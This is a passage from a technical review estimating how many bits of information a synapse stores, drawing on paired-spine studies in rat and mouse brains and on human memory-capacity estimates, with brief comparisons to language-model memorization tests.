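| Dentate gyrus, control for 30 minutes | 2.7 | 6.5 sizes, 2.7 bits | 5 sizes, 2.0 bits |
| Dentate gyrus, 30 minutes after stimulation | 1.7 | 12.9 sizes, 3.7 bits | 10 sizes, 3.0 bits |
| Dentate gyrus, control for 2 hours | 2.3 | – | 6 sizes, 2.1 bits |
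| Dentate gyrus, 2 hours after stimulation | 1.8 | – | 8 sizes, 2.7 bits |

Most of the gap between the two regions arises because the pairs matched much less closely in the dentate gyrus. The range of sizes explains little of it. If the control spines in the dentate gyrus had covered a 163-fold range, like all the spines in the CA1 block, instead of a 73-fold one, the 2015 formula would still give only about 2.9 bits.

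Control pairs in the dentate gyrus were not detectably more alike in size than randomly paired spines, which had the same median CV of 0.46. The formula would therefore give random pairs 6.5 sizes too, which makes the estimate of 2.7 bits hard to interpret. Synapses in the dentate gyrus may really be imprecise. Alternatively, two synapses from the same axon may share less of their history there than in CA1, in which case the method would underestimate their precision.

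Bromer and colleagues give three reasons to consider the second possibility. Neurons in the dentate gyrus rarely fire, so two synapses have fewer shared events to average over. When these neurons fire, the spikes travel only weakly back into the dendrites, which could make each synapse depend more on local activity. The dentate gyrus also keeps producing new neurons in adulthood, and a young neuron has had little time to build up a history.

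#### Does stimulation add a bit?

The rise in bits after stimulation is less certain than it appears. In the 2015 formula, the number of bits can rise because the range of sizes grows or because the pairs match more closely. The change in range alone would have raised the result from 2.7 to about 3.05 bits. The rest of the increase depends on closer matching, measured as a lower CV. With ten control pairs and eight stimulated ones, the difference in CV could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.42). The change in the distribution of spine sizes was clearer, since it involved about 400 spines.

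The results for individual rats add to the doubt. Thirty minutes after stimulation, the binning method gave an increase from 2.0 to 3.1 bits in one rat, but only from 1.8 to 1.9 in the other. The electrical measure showed more strengthening in the rat with almost no increase in bits. After two hours, the other two rats both showed increases, from 2.2 to 2.7 bits and from 1.9 to 2.9. Samavat and colleagues conclude that stimulation raises storage capacity for at least two hours. The two-hour results support this better than the thirty-minute results do, but they come from only two rats.

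Despite these problems, the comparison between regions gives reason to doubt that 4.7 bits applies to all synapses. The same team used the same proxy and formula on two parts of the same structure, and the results differed by two bits, or a factor of four in the number of sizes.

### Two to three bits across mammals

Karbowski and Urban (2023), in *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal*, covered many more brains by defining information differently. They collected published measurements of spines from mice, rats, rabbits, cats, macaques, dolphins, humans and echidnas. Most of these studies gave only the mean and standard deviation of spine size, with no data on pairs.

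Their measure is the entropy of the distribution of sizes. A continuous quantity such as volume has infinitely many possible values, so its entropy depends on how finely one distinguishes them. If ρ(x) is the probability density of size x and Δx is the smallest difference that counts, then

$$H = -\int_0^\infty \rho(x)\,\log_2\!\big[\rho(x)\,\Delta x\big]\,dx$$

For example, if volumes were spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 cubic micrometres and the smallest meaningful difference were 0.025, there would be eight sizes and the entropy would be three bits.

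Bartol and colleagues took the smallest meaningful difference from pairs of real synapses. Karbowski and Urban derived it from an assumption about molecules. The skeleton of a spine consists largely of the protein actin, and they assumed that the number of actin molecules across a spine fluctuates at random, as the number of raindrops landing on a paving stone does. For volume, this leads to

$$\Delta x = 0.226\,\langle V\rangle^{5/6}$$

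where ⟨V⟩ is the average spine volume in cubic micrometres. With an average volume of 0.1, Δx is about 0.033, or a third of the average.

Karbowski and Urban found 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine in volume and surface area, equivalent to about 4 to 10 sizes. For spine volume in the rat hippocampus, they found 2.7 to 2.8 bits, well below the 4.1 to 4.7 bits from the CA1 pairs. They attribute the gap to the difference in method. They treat differences smaller than about a third of the average spine size as noise, while the noise estimated from the CA1 pairs is about 8% of each spine's own volume.

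The absolute numbers are therefore only as reliable as the assumption about actin. Doubling Δx removes exactly one bit from every estimate, and halving it adds one. Karbowski and Urban calculate that changing the assumed noise by 50% can change the entropy by as much as 40%.

Their main conclusion depends little on the noise. For a given average size, entropy is highest when sizes follow an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean. In most of the volume and area data, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.3 times the mean, and the entropy reached 90 to 100% of the maximum. This held for most regions of the cortex and hippocampus, including the human cingulate cortex, where the data came from thousands of spines in two people aged 40 and 85. The cerebellum was an exception, because its spines are so uniform in size that their entropy reached only 35 to 45%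 of the maximum.

Karbowski and Urban see this as a sign that spines make nearly the best possible use of limited space and energy. But they also describe spine sizes as almost as random as possible for their average, and a random process unrelated to memory could produce such sizes too.

The measured entropy of spine length is about four to five bits, which is higher than that of spine volume. But in the CA1 pairs, neck length, which is part of spine length, was poorly matched between synapses with the same history. A quantity can therefore vary widely between spines, and so have high entropy, even if shared activity has little control over it.

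### Cortex and human tissue

Evidence on paired synapses in the cortex is mixed. Bartol and colleagues mention a reconstruction of mouse cortex in which paired spines were significantly similar in volume. Dorkenwald, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons*, analysed a much larger mouse sample of 1,735 connections among 334 neurons of one type. These synapses fell into two overlapping size groups, small and large. Synapses joining the same two neurons tended to belong to the same group, but the remaining variation in their sizes was not correlated.

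A synapse can store at most one bit by belonging to one of two groups. If the remaining variation is unrelated to shared history, these synapses are far less precise than those in CA1. Samavat and colleagues expect a closer analysis to find more than one bit. They point out that many of the cortical pairs were on different dendrites of the same neuron, and so may not have shared their history as fully as neighbours on one dendrite. The objection is fair because synapses on different dendrites in CA1 did not match either, although those dendrites probably belonged to different neurons. The two groups also disappeared when Dorkenwald and colleagues included a broader population of cortical synapses, so a two-state description does not fit the cortex as a whole.

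The evidence for humans is less direct. Watson, Vargas-Barroso and colleagues (2025) studied connections between neurons in CA3, a part of the hippocampus next to CA1, and found that human synapses there transmit spikes reliably and precisely. By the averaging formula above, a more reliable synapse needs fewer spikes to reach a given precision, so human synapses might be able to set their strengths faster than the rat figures imply. Calculating the number of distinguishable strengths from this reliability would also require knowing how much strengths vary.

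*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* (2025) measured synapses in the human entorhinal cortex and found that their characteristics varied relatively little from person to person. But estimating how many distinct strengths a synapse can have requires comparing two synapses that the same axon forms on the same dendrite. For human tissue, the closest substitute so far is the entropy that Karbowski and Urban calculated from the overall spread of synapse sizes.

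## How much of a synapse's size is stored information

The 4.7 and 4.1 bits reported for CA1 describe how finely spine sizes can differ. To find how much information is stored, one has to subtract the uncertainty about a synapse's size that would remain even if its full history of activity were known. Size differences between synapses that connect the same axon to the same dendrite give an estimate of that uncertainty.

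### Strengths that overlap

With the spacing Bartol and colleagues chose, 31% of the synapses that plasticity sets to a given strength end up with a size that belongs to a neighbouring strength. Knowing the size therefore leaves about 1.2 bits of uncertainty about the intended strength. Subtracting this from 4.7 bits leaves 3.5 bits.

A calculation that does not divide the sizes into levels gives almost the same result. A bell curve with standard deviation s has the same entropy as an even spread over a width of 4.13s, where 4.13 is √(2πe). On a logarithmic scale, a 60-fold range has a length of ln 60, and a CV of 0.083 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.083. If the sizes are spread evenly over the range, the mutual information is

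$$I \approx \log_2\frac{\ln 60}{4.13 \times 0.083} = \log_2\frac{4.094}{0.343} \approx 3.6 \text{ bits}$$

This is still too high, because 0.083 is the median CV of the pairs, not the standard deviation of the noise, s. Two random draws from the same bell curve often land close together by chance. If the noise is Gaussian, the median CV is 0.67s when the formula for each pair's standard deviation divides by N − 1, and 0.48s when it divides by N. Samavat and colleagues divide by N − 1, so their median of 0.12 implies that s is about 0.18. Bartol and colleagues used NumPy, which divides by N by default. If they kept that default, their 0.083 implies nearly the same s. Putting 0.18 into the equation gives 2.5 bits, as much as a synapse could store with five or six perfectly reliable strengths.

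Neither team made this calculation, which uses the simplification that the sizes are evenly spread. If they instead follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, with the overall spread that Samavat and colleagues measured, the result is 2.3 bits. The small number of pairs adds more uncertainty. Moving the median CV up or down by one standard error gives a range of 2.0 to 3.2 bits.

The true figure could be higher if something other than noise in plasticity causes some of the size difference within a pair. Measurement error is far too small to matter, but a difference in the synapses' ages might contribute, and nobody knows how old they are.

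The estimate of 2.5 bits may also be too high, because it measures what a synapse's size reveals about everything the pair has in common, including spontaneous activity unrelated to anything the animal learned. The two synapses might also match for reasons other than activity, such as an exchange of molecules along the axon.

### Two sizes in the visual cortex

*Binary and analog variation of synapses between cortical pyramidal neurons* gives a much lower figure for the mouse visual cortex, where Dorkenwald and colleagues found one group of small synapses and one of large synapses. On a logarithmic scale, two overlapping bell curves fitted the head volumes of the 1,960 synapses far better than one did. The small synapses made up 77% of the total and had a typical head volume of 0.038 cubic micrometres, compared with 0.17 for the large ones. Sizes within each group still varied, with a standard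 deviation equivalent to a factor of about 1.7.

In 160 cases, one neuron made exactly two synapses onto another. According to the fitted model, both synapses were small in 49% of these pairs, both were large in 33%, and one was of each kind in 18%. If whether one synapse was small or large were independent of the other, about 49% of the pairs would have one of each kind.

Once group was accounted for, the sizes of paired synapses were not correlated, so activity may set only the group. In that case a synapse's size stores at most 0.78 bits, the entropy of a choice between two groups that hold 77% and 23% of synapses. The figure is lower still because some pairs have one synapse in each group. If the same activity sets the group of both synapses, with a 10% chance of error for each, they will end up in different groups about 18% of the time, as observed. This leaves about half a bit for each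 paired synapse, since paired synapses are split more evenly between the groups.

The evidence for two separate groups is not very strong. A test of whether the sizes of paired synapses really have two peaks was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Dorkenwald and colleagues accept that the model may be no more than a convenient description. The low figure does not depend on it, however. If sizes follow a single bell curve on the logarithmic scale and ρ is the correlation within pairs, then a fraction 1 − ρ of the variance is noise, and

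$$I \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

The correlation between the paired volumes was 0.42, which gives 0.4 bits.

These pairs include synapses on different branches of a neuron, so the weak match could mean that the two synapses in a pair did not fully share their history. If so, distant pairs should match less well than close ones. Dorkenwald and colleagues split the pairs at the median distance of 46.5 micrometres and found that the groups matched at least as well in the more distant half.

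Synapse pairs that share both an axon and a dendrite do not support the higher figure either. In *Relative Contributions of Specific Activity Histories and Spontaneous Processes to Size Remodeling*, Dvorkin and Ziv (2016) reanalysed a published reconstruction of mouse cortex and found 124 such pairs. The correlation between the areas of their postsynaptic densities, the protein layers that hold the receptors, was only 0.23. This is compatible with the significant similarity that Bartol and colleagues cited for mouse cortex, since even a correlation this weak is statistically significant in a sample of this size.

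The table gives the formula's result for each set of pairs. The correlation for CA1 is calculated from the noise and spread used above, and the others were measured directly. The values are only roughly comparable, because the studies measured size in different ways and the formula assumes a logarithmic scale.

| Synapses | Pairs | Correlation in size | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat CA1, same dendrite | 10 | 0.96 | 2.3 |
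| Mouse visual cortex, any dendrite | 160 | 0.42 | 0.4 |
| Mouse cortex, same dendrite | 124 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Rat cortex in culture, same dendrite | 40 | 0.23 | 0.2 |

CA1 synapses may really store ten times as much information as cortical ones. Dorkenwald and colleagues suggest that each kind of connection has its own distribution of sizes, and that mixing many kinds hides the pattern. But the outlier in the table also comes from the smallest sample. Dvorkin and Ziv also describe 17 pairs from adult rat hippocampus, apparently the ones Bartol and colleagues used, as differing in volume by a factor of about two on average. A few badly matched pairs could raise the average above the median of 18%, but hardly by that much, so the two descriptions are hard to reconcile.

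Some of the graded variation in the size of cortical synapses could come from activity in one small part of a neuron. That variation would store information about local events, even though a comparison of distant synapses counts it as noise. This is the most promising argument that cortical synapses store more information than such comparisons suggest. Dorkenwald and colleagues mention the possibility but think spontaneous fluctuation explains much of the variation.

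### Sizes that change without instruction

Synapses change size on their own. Dvorkin and Ziv imaged synapses between cultured rat cortical neurons every half hour or hour, using a fluorescent label on PSD-95, a protein of the postsynaptic density. The label's brightness tracks the synapse's size. Over 48 hours, the difference between a synapse's largest and smallest size averaged 37% of its mean size. Stimulation strong enough to cause long-term potentiation enlarges synapses by a similar amount.

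To find out how much of this change came from activity, they compared pairs of synapses again, this time asking whether the two grew and shrank together. For synapses with the same axon and the same dendrite, the correlation between the changes was 0.34. For synapses from different axons onto the same neuron, the lowest average was 0.06, which represents changes that affect the whole cell. Imperfect measurement also weakens any correlation. When Dvorkin and Ziv varied the brightness of the laser so that all the synapses appeared to change together, the measured correlation was only 0.78. The shares are then

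$$\text{activity history} = \frac{0.34-0.06}{0.78} \approx 0.36, \qquad \text{spontaneous} = \frac{0.78-0.34}{0.78} \approx 0.56$$

A second measure of correlation gave similar values. Dvorkin and Ziv attribute about 40% of the changes in synapse size to specific activity histories, 10% to cell-wide processes and 50% to spontaneous processes in single synapses.

They regard 40% as a maximum, and the share could be much lower. In the experiments that gave the 0.34, synapses from different axons had a correlation of 0.18. Using that value instead of the 0.06, which came from a different set of experiments, would reduce the share to about 20%. But some of the 0.18 may reflect shared activity, because bursts of spikes often spread through the whole culture.

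Blocking all spikes reduced the average size range from 37% to about 23% but did not stop the changes. *Long-Term Relationships between Synaptic Tenacity, Synaptic Remodeling, and Network Activity* (2009) also found considerable drift without network activity. In active networks, large synapses tended to shrink and small ones to grow, so the distribution of sizes stayed the same while individual synapses changed size. *Synaptic Size Dynamics as an Effectively Stochastic Process* (2014) treats these changes as effectively random.

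Cultured neurons lack the chemical signals that accompany attention or reward in a living animal, and these signals may give activity more control over synapses at important moments. Dvorkin and Ziv point out that, if so, synapses with a shared history should match better in a living brain than in a dish, but the correlation in mouse cortex was the same as in the dish.

The 2.5-bit estimate for CA1 already includes the effect of drift, because two synapses that drift independently grow apart, which increases the size difference within the pair. The close match in CA1 is hard to explain if those synapses drifted as much as the cultured ones, unless their shared activity kept pulling them back to the same size. Drift does limit how long a synapse keeps information about any particular event, so its size can reflect the past few days precisely but contain almost nothing about last year.

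#### Stable populations of unstable synapses

A memory has to depend on which synapses are large, and drift disturbs that pattern. Karbowski and Urban argue that memory can last despite drift because it is stored in the whole population of synapses. As support, they show that the distribution of spine sizes in the human hippocampus looks nearly the same from the age of two to 71. But a distribution that is the same in everyone can't contain what any one person has learned, and rearranging the same spines would leave it unchanged.

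A better version of the argument is that many synapses hold each memory, so their independent errors partly cancel. Dvorkin and Ziv cite an estimate that learning a new motor skill involves about 410,000 synapses in a mouse's motor cortex. That many synapses could preserve a skill even if each one was unreliable, but because the skill is spread across them, each holds only a little information about it.

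Observations in living mice fit this picture. Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, activated neurons in CA3 with light and recorded calcium signals in CA1 spines on the opposite side of the brain. They imaged the same spines every four days for 16 days. About four in five of the 175 spines that ever responded did so in only one session, but the fraction of spines responding on each dendrite stayed steady. A spine could fail to respond even if its connection remained, because these synapses often fail to release neurotransmitter. Averaging over many trials should have reduced this problem.

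Spines also appear and disappear. Rais and Wiegert report that earlier estimates of spine turnover in CA1 range from high stability to almost complete replacement within a few weeks. They add that many of those studies used repeated anaesthesia, which affects spines. In their own recordings without anaesthesia, the spines that responded were larger and more stable than the others. The largest synapses may therefore hold information for longer than average ones.

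### How well size predicts strength

Everything so far has used a synapse's size as a proxy for its strength. Dorkenwald and colleagues cite evidence from Holler and colleagues (2021) that the combined size of the synapses joining two neurons approximately predicts the measured strength of the connection. This evidence is direct because it comes from electrical recordings and anatomy of the same connections.

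Rais and Wiegert found a much weaker relationship in living mice. Among the responding spines, the correlation between head volume and the size of the calcium signal was 0.27, so volume accounted for only about 7% of the variation. But a calcium signal measures strength only indirectly and may not be proportional to it, and light microscopy measures a spine's volume less exactly than electron microscopy. The result confirms that larger spines tend to be stronger but provides little evidence of how precisely size follows strength.

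A synapse's strength also depends on its sending side. *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses* (2022) measured neurotransmitter release at single CA3-to-CA1 synapses. When the surrounding fluid contained little calcium, release probability accounted for 85% of the variation in synaptic strength. Part of this relationship is built in, because the study calculated strength by multiplying release probability by two other quantities. Still, two spines of equal size would differ in strength if their axons released neurotransmitter with different probabilities, and size is only imperfectly correlated with release probability.

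Strength might also rise in steps while size varies smoothly. Receptors and release sites line up across a synapse in small clusters. *Nano-organization of synapses defines synaptic release properties at cortical neuron dendritic spines* (2025) reports that larger spines have more of these clusters, not bigger ones. If each cluster adds a fixed amount of strength, a small difference in spine volume may not change strength.

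Size is an imperfect proxy for a synapse's strength, so an estimate based on size can be too low or too high. If activity sets the strength and size follows only loosely, size holds less information than strength does, and the estimate is too low. The estimate is too high if activity sets the size and strength follows loosely, because some of the information in the size never affects how the synapse works. *Bayesian reconstruction of memories stored in neural networks from their connectivity* (2023), which models how someone could recover memories from a map of the brain's wiring, adds noise to every synaptic weight to represent errors in measuring spines, the imperfect match between volume and strength, and randomness in learning.

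Bartol and colleagues have some evidence that the match within CA1 pairs is not limited to head volume. The areas of the postsynaptic densities also matched within pairs, and so did the number of neurotransmitter packets close to the axon's membrane. These features are more directly involved in transmission than head volume is.

### Reading an unreliable synapse

Even a precise synaptic strength is hard to detect when most spikes release no neurotransmitter. By the averaging formula that Bartol and colleagues used for plasticity, a synapse with a release probability of 0.2 needs about 581 spikes to reach a CV of 0.083. This takes nearly ten minutes at one spike per second, or 23 seconds at 25 per second. Across the release probabilities and firing rates they considered, the time ranges from about six seconds to 22 minutes. With the larger noise estimate of 0.18, the synapse needs only about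 125 spikes, or two minutes at one per second, because the number of spikes is inversely proportional to the square of the CV.

A single spike gives very little information about a synapse's strength. Suppose a synapse is equally likely to be weak, with a release probability of 0.1, or strong, with a release probability of 0.5. Observing whether one spike causes a release provides about 0.15 bits of information about whether the synapse is weak or strong.

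This limits how fast a neuron can read one synapse, but not how much the synapse stores. Neurons also rarely need to read synapses one at a time. If spikes reach 100 synapses at the same moment, and each synapse has a release probability of 0.2, about 20 will release neurotransmitter, with a standard deviation of four. The relative error of the total is 20%, compared with 200% for one synapse. The total input to the receiving neuron therefore reflects the combined strength of its active synapses almost at once, though not the strength of any single one. A perceptron's output likewise depends only on the sum of its weighted inputs.

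Bartol and colleagues suggest that unreliable release may be useful. It could save energy, because a memory needs a stable synapse but not a response to every spike. They also compare it to dropout in artificial networks, though both ideas are speculative.

### Counting matched synapses once

The close match within CA1 pairs is the evidence that synapses are precise, but it also means that the two synapses store mostly the same information. A perfectly matched second synapse would add nothing. If both synapses follow the same history with independent noise, averaging them reduces the noise by a factor of √2, which adds half a bit. The pair then stores about 3.0 bits about that history, rather than the 5.0 bits that counting each synapse separately would give.

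This kind of repetition probably lowers the brain's total only modestly. In the visual cortex sample, 89% of the connections between neurons consisted of a single synapse. Counting each of the 1,735 connections once, instead of all 1,960 synapses, lowers the sample's total by 11%. The true reduction could be somewhat larger, because two neurons may share more synapses outside the block of tissue.

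Synapses between different neurons can also repeat the same information, and this could matter far more. In Hopfield's network, each connection strength had an entropy of 4.6 bits, all determined by the data, yet the network stored at most 0.28 bits per connection. Comparing pairs of synapses cannot measure this overlap. That would require knowing what a whole circuit had learned, which nobody knows for any part of a mammal's brain. If the noise in each synapse is independent, the sizes of all the synapses together can store at most 2.5 bits times the number of synapses, and the actual amount may be many times lower.

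### What size leaves out

Some parts of a synapse's state, such as the diameter of the spine's neck, could raise the total. Neck diameter has an r² of 0.70 within CA1 pairs, which would correspond to about 1.3 bits by the correlation formula, nearly all of it in addition to the information in head volume. This estimate is probably too high, because Bartol and colleagues always plotted the larger spine of each pair on the same axis, which produces some correlation even between unrelated values.

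A synapse's response also depends on its recent use. During a burst of spikes, some synapses release more neurotransmitter with each spike and others release less. Samavat and colleagues include this behaviour in their definition of synaptic strength, along with the probability of release and the number of receptors. They expect biochemical and structural changes on other timescales to add to the capacity they measured. Molecular states could also control how easily a synapse changes, as in the models with hidden states. Electron microscope images of spine heads don't show any of this directly. The pattern of connections between neurons also stores information, which measurements of synapse size don't include.

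An additional variable increases the information a synapse stores only if it depends on what the synapse has experienced and carries information that size does not. Release probability is the best candidate so far. Dvorkin and Ziv mention recordings from cortical neurons in which synapses made by one axon onto the same neuron had remarkably similar release properties, even on different dendrites. Two cortical synapses of quite different sizes may therefore share a finely adjusted property. Learning may not have set that property, however, since the match could also come from fixed characteristics of the two neurons.

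## How much people can be shown to remember

Researchers cannot tell what a person has learned from the sizes of their synapses, but they can test the person's memory by asking questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tested language models in a similar way, asking them about the invented people in their training data. Both kinds of test measure only information that can be retrieved, so a memory test gives only a minimum for how much the brain stores.

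### Two bits per second

The psychologist Thomas Landauer estimated how much information human memory holds in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), using experiments by himself and others. As Merkle (1988) explains in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, participants read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, sentences, nonsense syllables and short passages of music. Minutes to days later, they took tests, often with true-or-false or multiple-choice questions, where even a vague memory helps. Often a second group took the same test without having seen the material, which showed how many answers people could guess correctly.

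Landauer divided the amount people remembered by the time they had spent memorizing, and got very nearly two bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, 16 waking hours a day for 70 years gives 2.9 × 10^9 bits, from which anything people forget after the test must be subtracted. Merkle puts the lifetime total at somewhat over 10^9 bits, which is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

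Landauer also tried other methods. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, describe one that used a dictionary to estimate how many words Stanford students knew and counted 30 to 50 bits for the sound of each word. They report that all of Landauer's estimates were on the order of 10^9 bits. Landauer's reply to a 1988 critique correctly describes the figure in its title, *An estimate of how much people remember, not of underlying cognitive capacities*.

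### Thousands of pictures

In *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details* (2008), Brady, Konkle and colleagues showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each, over 5.5 hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and chose the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5% of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6% when it showed another object of the same kind, and 87.2% when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Guessing would give 50%. The participants had not known which pictures would be tested, so they must have remembered details of most of the 2,500.

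Participants also watched for repeated pictures during the session. They noticed about 80% of repeats even when 1,023 other pictures and roughly two hours separated the two showings, and they rarely mistook a new picture for a repeat.

Brady and colleagues used a model of Landauer's to express the test results in bits. In this model, every picture gets a random code. If a new picture gets a code already in memory, both pictures in the pair seem familiar and the person has to guess. A code of 13.8 bits has about 14,000 possible values. With 2,500 pictures in memory, a new one has about a 16% chance of matching an existing code, so the person chooses wrongly about 8% of the time, close to the observed rate. Telling apart objects of the same kind takes two more bits per picture, and telling apart states of the same object takes another two, for a total of 17.8 bits per picture.

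For all 2,500 pictures, this comes to 44,500 bits, or 2.2 bits per second of the session. The rate is close to Landauer's, but the two estimates are not independent because they use the same kind of conversion.

The code length is a poor measure of how much people saw. Brady and colleagues point out that remembering 80% of 100 landscapes would require the same code length as remembering 80% of 100 coloured letters. A memory could contain much more visual information than this, but nobody knows how the brain encodes it.

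The model's estimate can also be higher than the test requires. A list of 2,500 codes of 13.8 bits each takes 34,500 bits. But a memory could do equally well on the first test by storing one yes-or-no mark for each of the about 14,000 possible codes, recording whether any picture had that code. This takes about 14,000 bits, or 5.7 per picture. A single choice between two pictures, if it is right 92.5% of the time, provides only 0.62 bits of information about which one the person saw.

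The amount people seem to remember also depends on the type of test. The review *Keeping it real* (2021) notes that other ways of testing visual memory have suggested a more modest capacity, though the memories people did have were no less detailed. More sensitive tests can also find memories that earlier tests missed. In *High-Fidelity Visual Long-Term Memory within an Unattended Blink of an Eye*, Kuhbandner, Rosas-Corona and Spachtholz (2017) showed people words on top of pictures for half a second each and asked them to watch for repeated words. In a surprise test, they recognized the pictures well above chance, although they had been attending to the words.

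### The contents of a language

Mollica and Piantadosi estimated how much an adult English speaker has learned about the language. For each kind of knowledge, they calculated a learner's initial uncertainty and subtracted the uncertainty an adult still has.

| Kind of knowledge | Low estimate (bits) | Best guess (bits) | High estimate (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 375 | 750 | 1,500 |
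| Sounds of words | 200,000 | 400,000 | 640,000 |
| Meanings of words | 553,809 | 12,000,000 | 40,000,000 |
| How common words are | 40,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| Grammar | 134 | 697 | 1,394 |
| Total | 794,318 | 12,481,447 | 40,762,894 |

Mollica and Piantadosi's best guess is that a person learning a language stores about 1.5 megabytes of information, 96% of it word meanings. They treat each meaning as a small region in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Using WordNet, a database of relations between words, they compared each word's distance from its near neighbours with its distance from remote words, which suggested 0.5 to 2 bits per dimension. One bit in each of 300 dimensions gives 300 bits per word, or 12 million bits for a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms. Two bits in each of 500 dimensions would give 40 million.

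The low estimate for meanings assumes that children already have all 40,000 concepts and only need to match each to its word. There are 40,000! possible matchings, so picking out the right one takes about 554,000 bits.

One estimate of the information in grammar is based on 111 textbook sentences that cover a wide range of constructions, and on the number of ways the words in each could group together. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. This method probably misses a good deal of grammar, such as which word orders English allows. But even if grammar took 100 times as many bits, the total for language would rise by less than 1%.

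Only part of the estimate comes from testing people. For word frequency, 251 participants judged which of two words was more common and were right 76.6% of the time. Mollica and Piantadosi inferred from this that people distinguish about four levels of frequency, or two bits per word. Nobody tested whether a person knows 300 bits about the meaning of "accordion". The total is therefore more a calculation of what a speaker must know than a measurement of what speakers can retrieve. It also leaves out conversational conventions, individual speakers' accents and common sequences of words.

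Spread over 18 years, 12.5 million bits is about 1,900 bits a day. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, a person would remember that much in about 16 minutes.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, approached lifetime memory by asking how fast people can take in information. They collected measurements of how quickly people perceive, choose and act. A fast typist hits ten keys a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist handles about ten bits per second. Rates for other tasks range from about five bits per second in simple choice experiments to 30–50 for recognizing objects, and Zheng and Meister take ten as typical.

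Memory contests give the clearest figures because random digits and shuffled cards contain a known amount of information, like the random sequences that Morris and colleagues gave to language models. One record holder studied binary digits for five minutes and correctly recalled 1,467 of them, a rate of 4.9 bits per second. Another memorized the order of a shuffled deck in 12.74 seconds. A deck has about 2^226 possible orders, so this is 17.7 bits per second. Both people were highly trained and had to retain the material only for minutes, so these records do not show that anyone could keep up the pace or remember the material for years.

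A person learning ten bits per second for 100 years, without sleep, would take in about 3 × 10^10 bits, or just under four gigabytes. Zheng and Meister describe this as the pace of a card-memorizing champion, but the champion's actual rate would give 5.6 × 10^10 bits. They add at most 6 × 10^9 bits for the genome's possible contribution to the brain's wiring. Even with the champion's actual rate, the total including the genome is thousands of times smaller than the 5 × 10^14 bits they get by giving each of 10^14 synapses five bits.

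The main objection is that ten bits per second counts only deliberate choices. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski published a reply in 2025, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the figure omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. But Sauerbrei found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks and memories. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, uses the example of solving a Rubik's cube, which takes only a few decisions a second. The measure counts those decisions but not the precise control of fingers and grip needed to carry them out. Jiang considers it an open question whether the brain also has a faster internal stream of plans or meanings.

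Zheng and Meister considered unconscious learning, citing kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly reorganized to match. The stripes narrowed the range of orientations the kittens saw from 180 degrees to about 40, and learning that restriction perfectly takes only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. The same restriction applies everywhere in the visual field, so the brain needs to learn it only once.

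The argument works for broad regularities but doesn't easily apply to motor skills. Someone learning to ride a bicycle has to adjust many movements to their own body and the particular bicycle. Landauer did not measure this kind of learning, and nobody seems to know how many bits it takes.

### Dividing by the number of synapses

Landauer's total, divided by 10^14 synapses, gives

$$\frac{10^{9}\ \text{bits}}{10^{14}\ \text{synapses}} = 10^{-5}\ \text{bits per synapse}$$

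or one bit for every 100,000 synapses. The other totals give similarly tiny results.

| What the total covers | Bits | Bits per synapse |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of English (Mollica and Piantadosi) | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1.25 × 10^−7 |
| A lifetime of learning (Landauer) | 10^9 | 10^−5 |
| 100 years at ten bits per second (Zheng and Meister) | 3 × 10^10 | 3 × 10^−4 |

A better estimate for the human brain is 200 trillion synapses, which would halve each result. How closely paired synapses match suggests that a synapse's size stores 0.2 to 2.5 bits, 20,000 to 250,000 times Landauer's figure.

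A synapse may be able to hold more than 10^−5 bits. Morris and colleagues filled their networks to capacity, but nobody has done the same with a person's memory. At two bits per second, supplying one bit for every synapse would take 1.6 million years, so a human lifetime is far too short to find the limit.

A test can make a language model appear to store just as little. A model with a billion parameters that answered every question in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* would show only about 1.3 × 10^−5 bits per parameter, because the test has too few questions to measure the model's capacity. The comparison with Landauer's estimate is not exact. He multiplied a learning rate by a lifetime, so the number of questions did not limit his result, but his method still counts only the kinds of learning that the tests cover.

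Many synapses also have functions that memory tests don't measure. By Zheng and Meister's figures, the primary visual cortex has about a billion neurons devoted to analysing images (10,000 modules of 100,000 neurons each). If one synapse in 100 took part in storing recallable facts, Landauer's total would amount to 10^−3 bits for each of those synapses. There is no obvious way to choose this fraction, though. Brady and colleagues suggest that the details of remembered objects may be stored throughout the visual system, including its early stages, so the same synapses could serve both perception and memory.

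The totals depend on assumed codes, so 10^−5 is not a strict minimum either. In the picture experiment, replacing the list of codes with yes-or-no marks cut the information required by more than half. Uncertainty of that size is small compared with a gap of four or five orders of magnitude.

Dividing by synapses also assumes that synapses hold the memories. Cook (2026), in *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, lists reasons to doubt this. For example, fruit fly larvae that learn to avoid an odour still avoid it after metamorphosis, even though the relevant synapses break down during the process. Cook proposes that lasting memories depend on patterns of gene activity in the cell nucleus, but calls part of this speculation. If the proposal were right, the number of synapses would be the wrong divisor for long-term memory.

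### Many synapses for each bit

The brain may instead use thousands of synapses for each bit it remembers. Zheng and Meister note that the gap leaves room for massive redundancy or inefficient learning rules. A memory test cannot show whether the extra synapses hold copies, hold other knowledge or are spare, because the person would give the same answers in each case.

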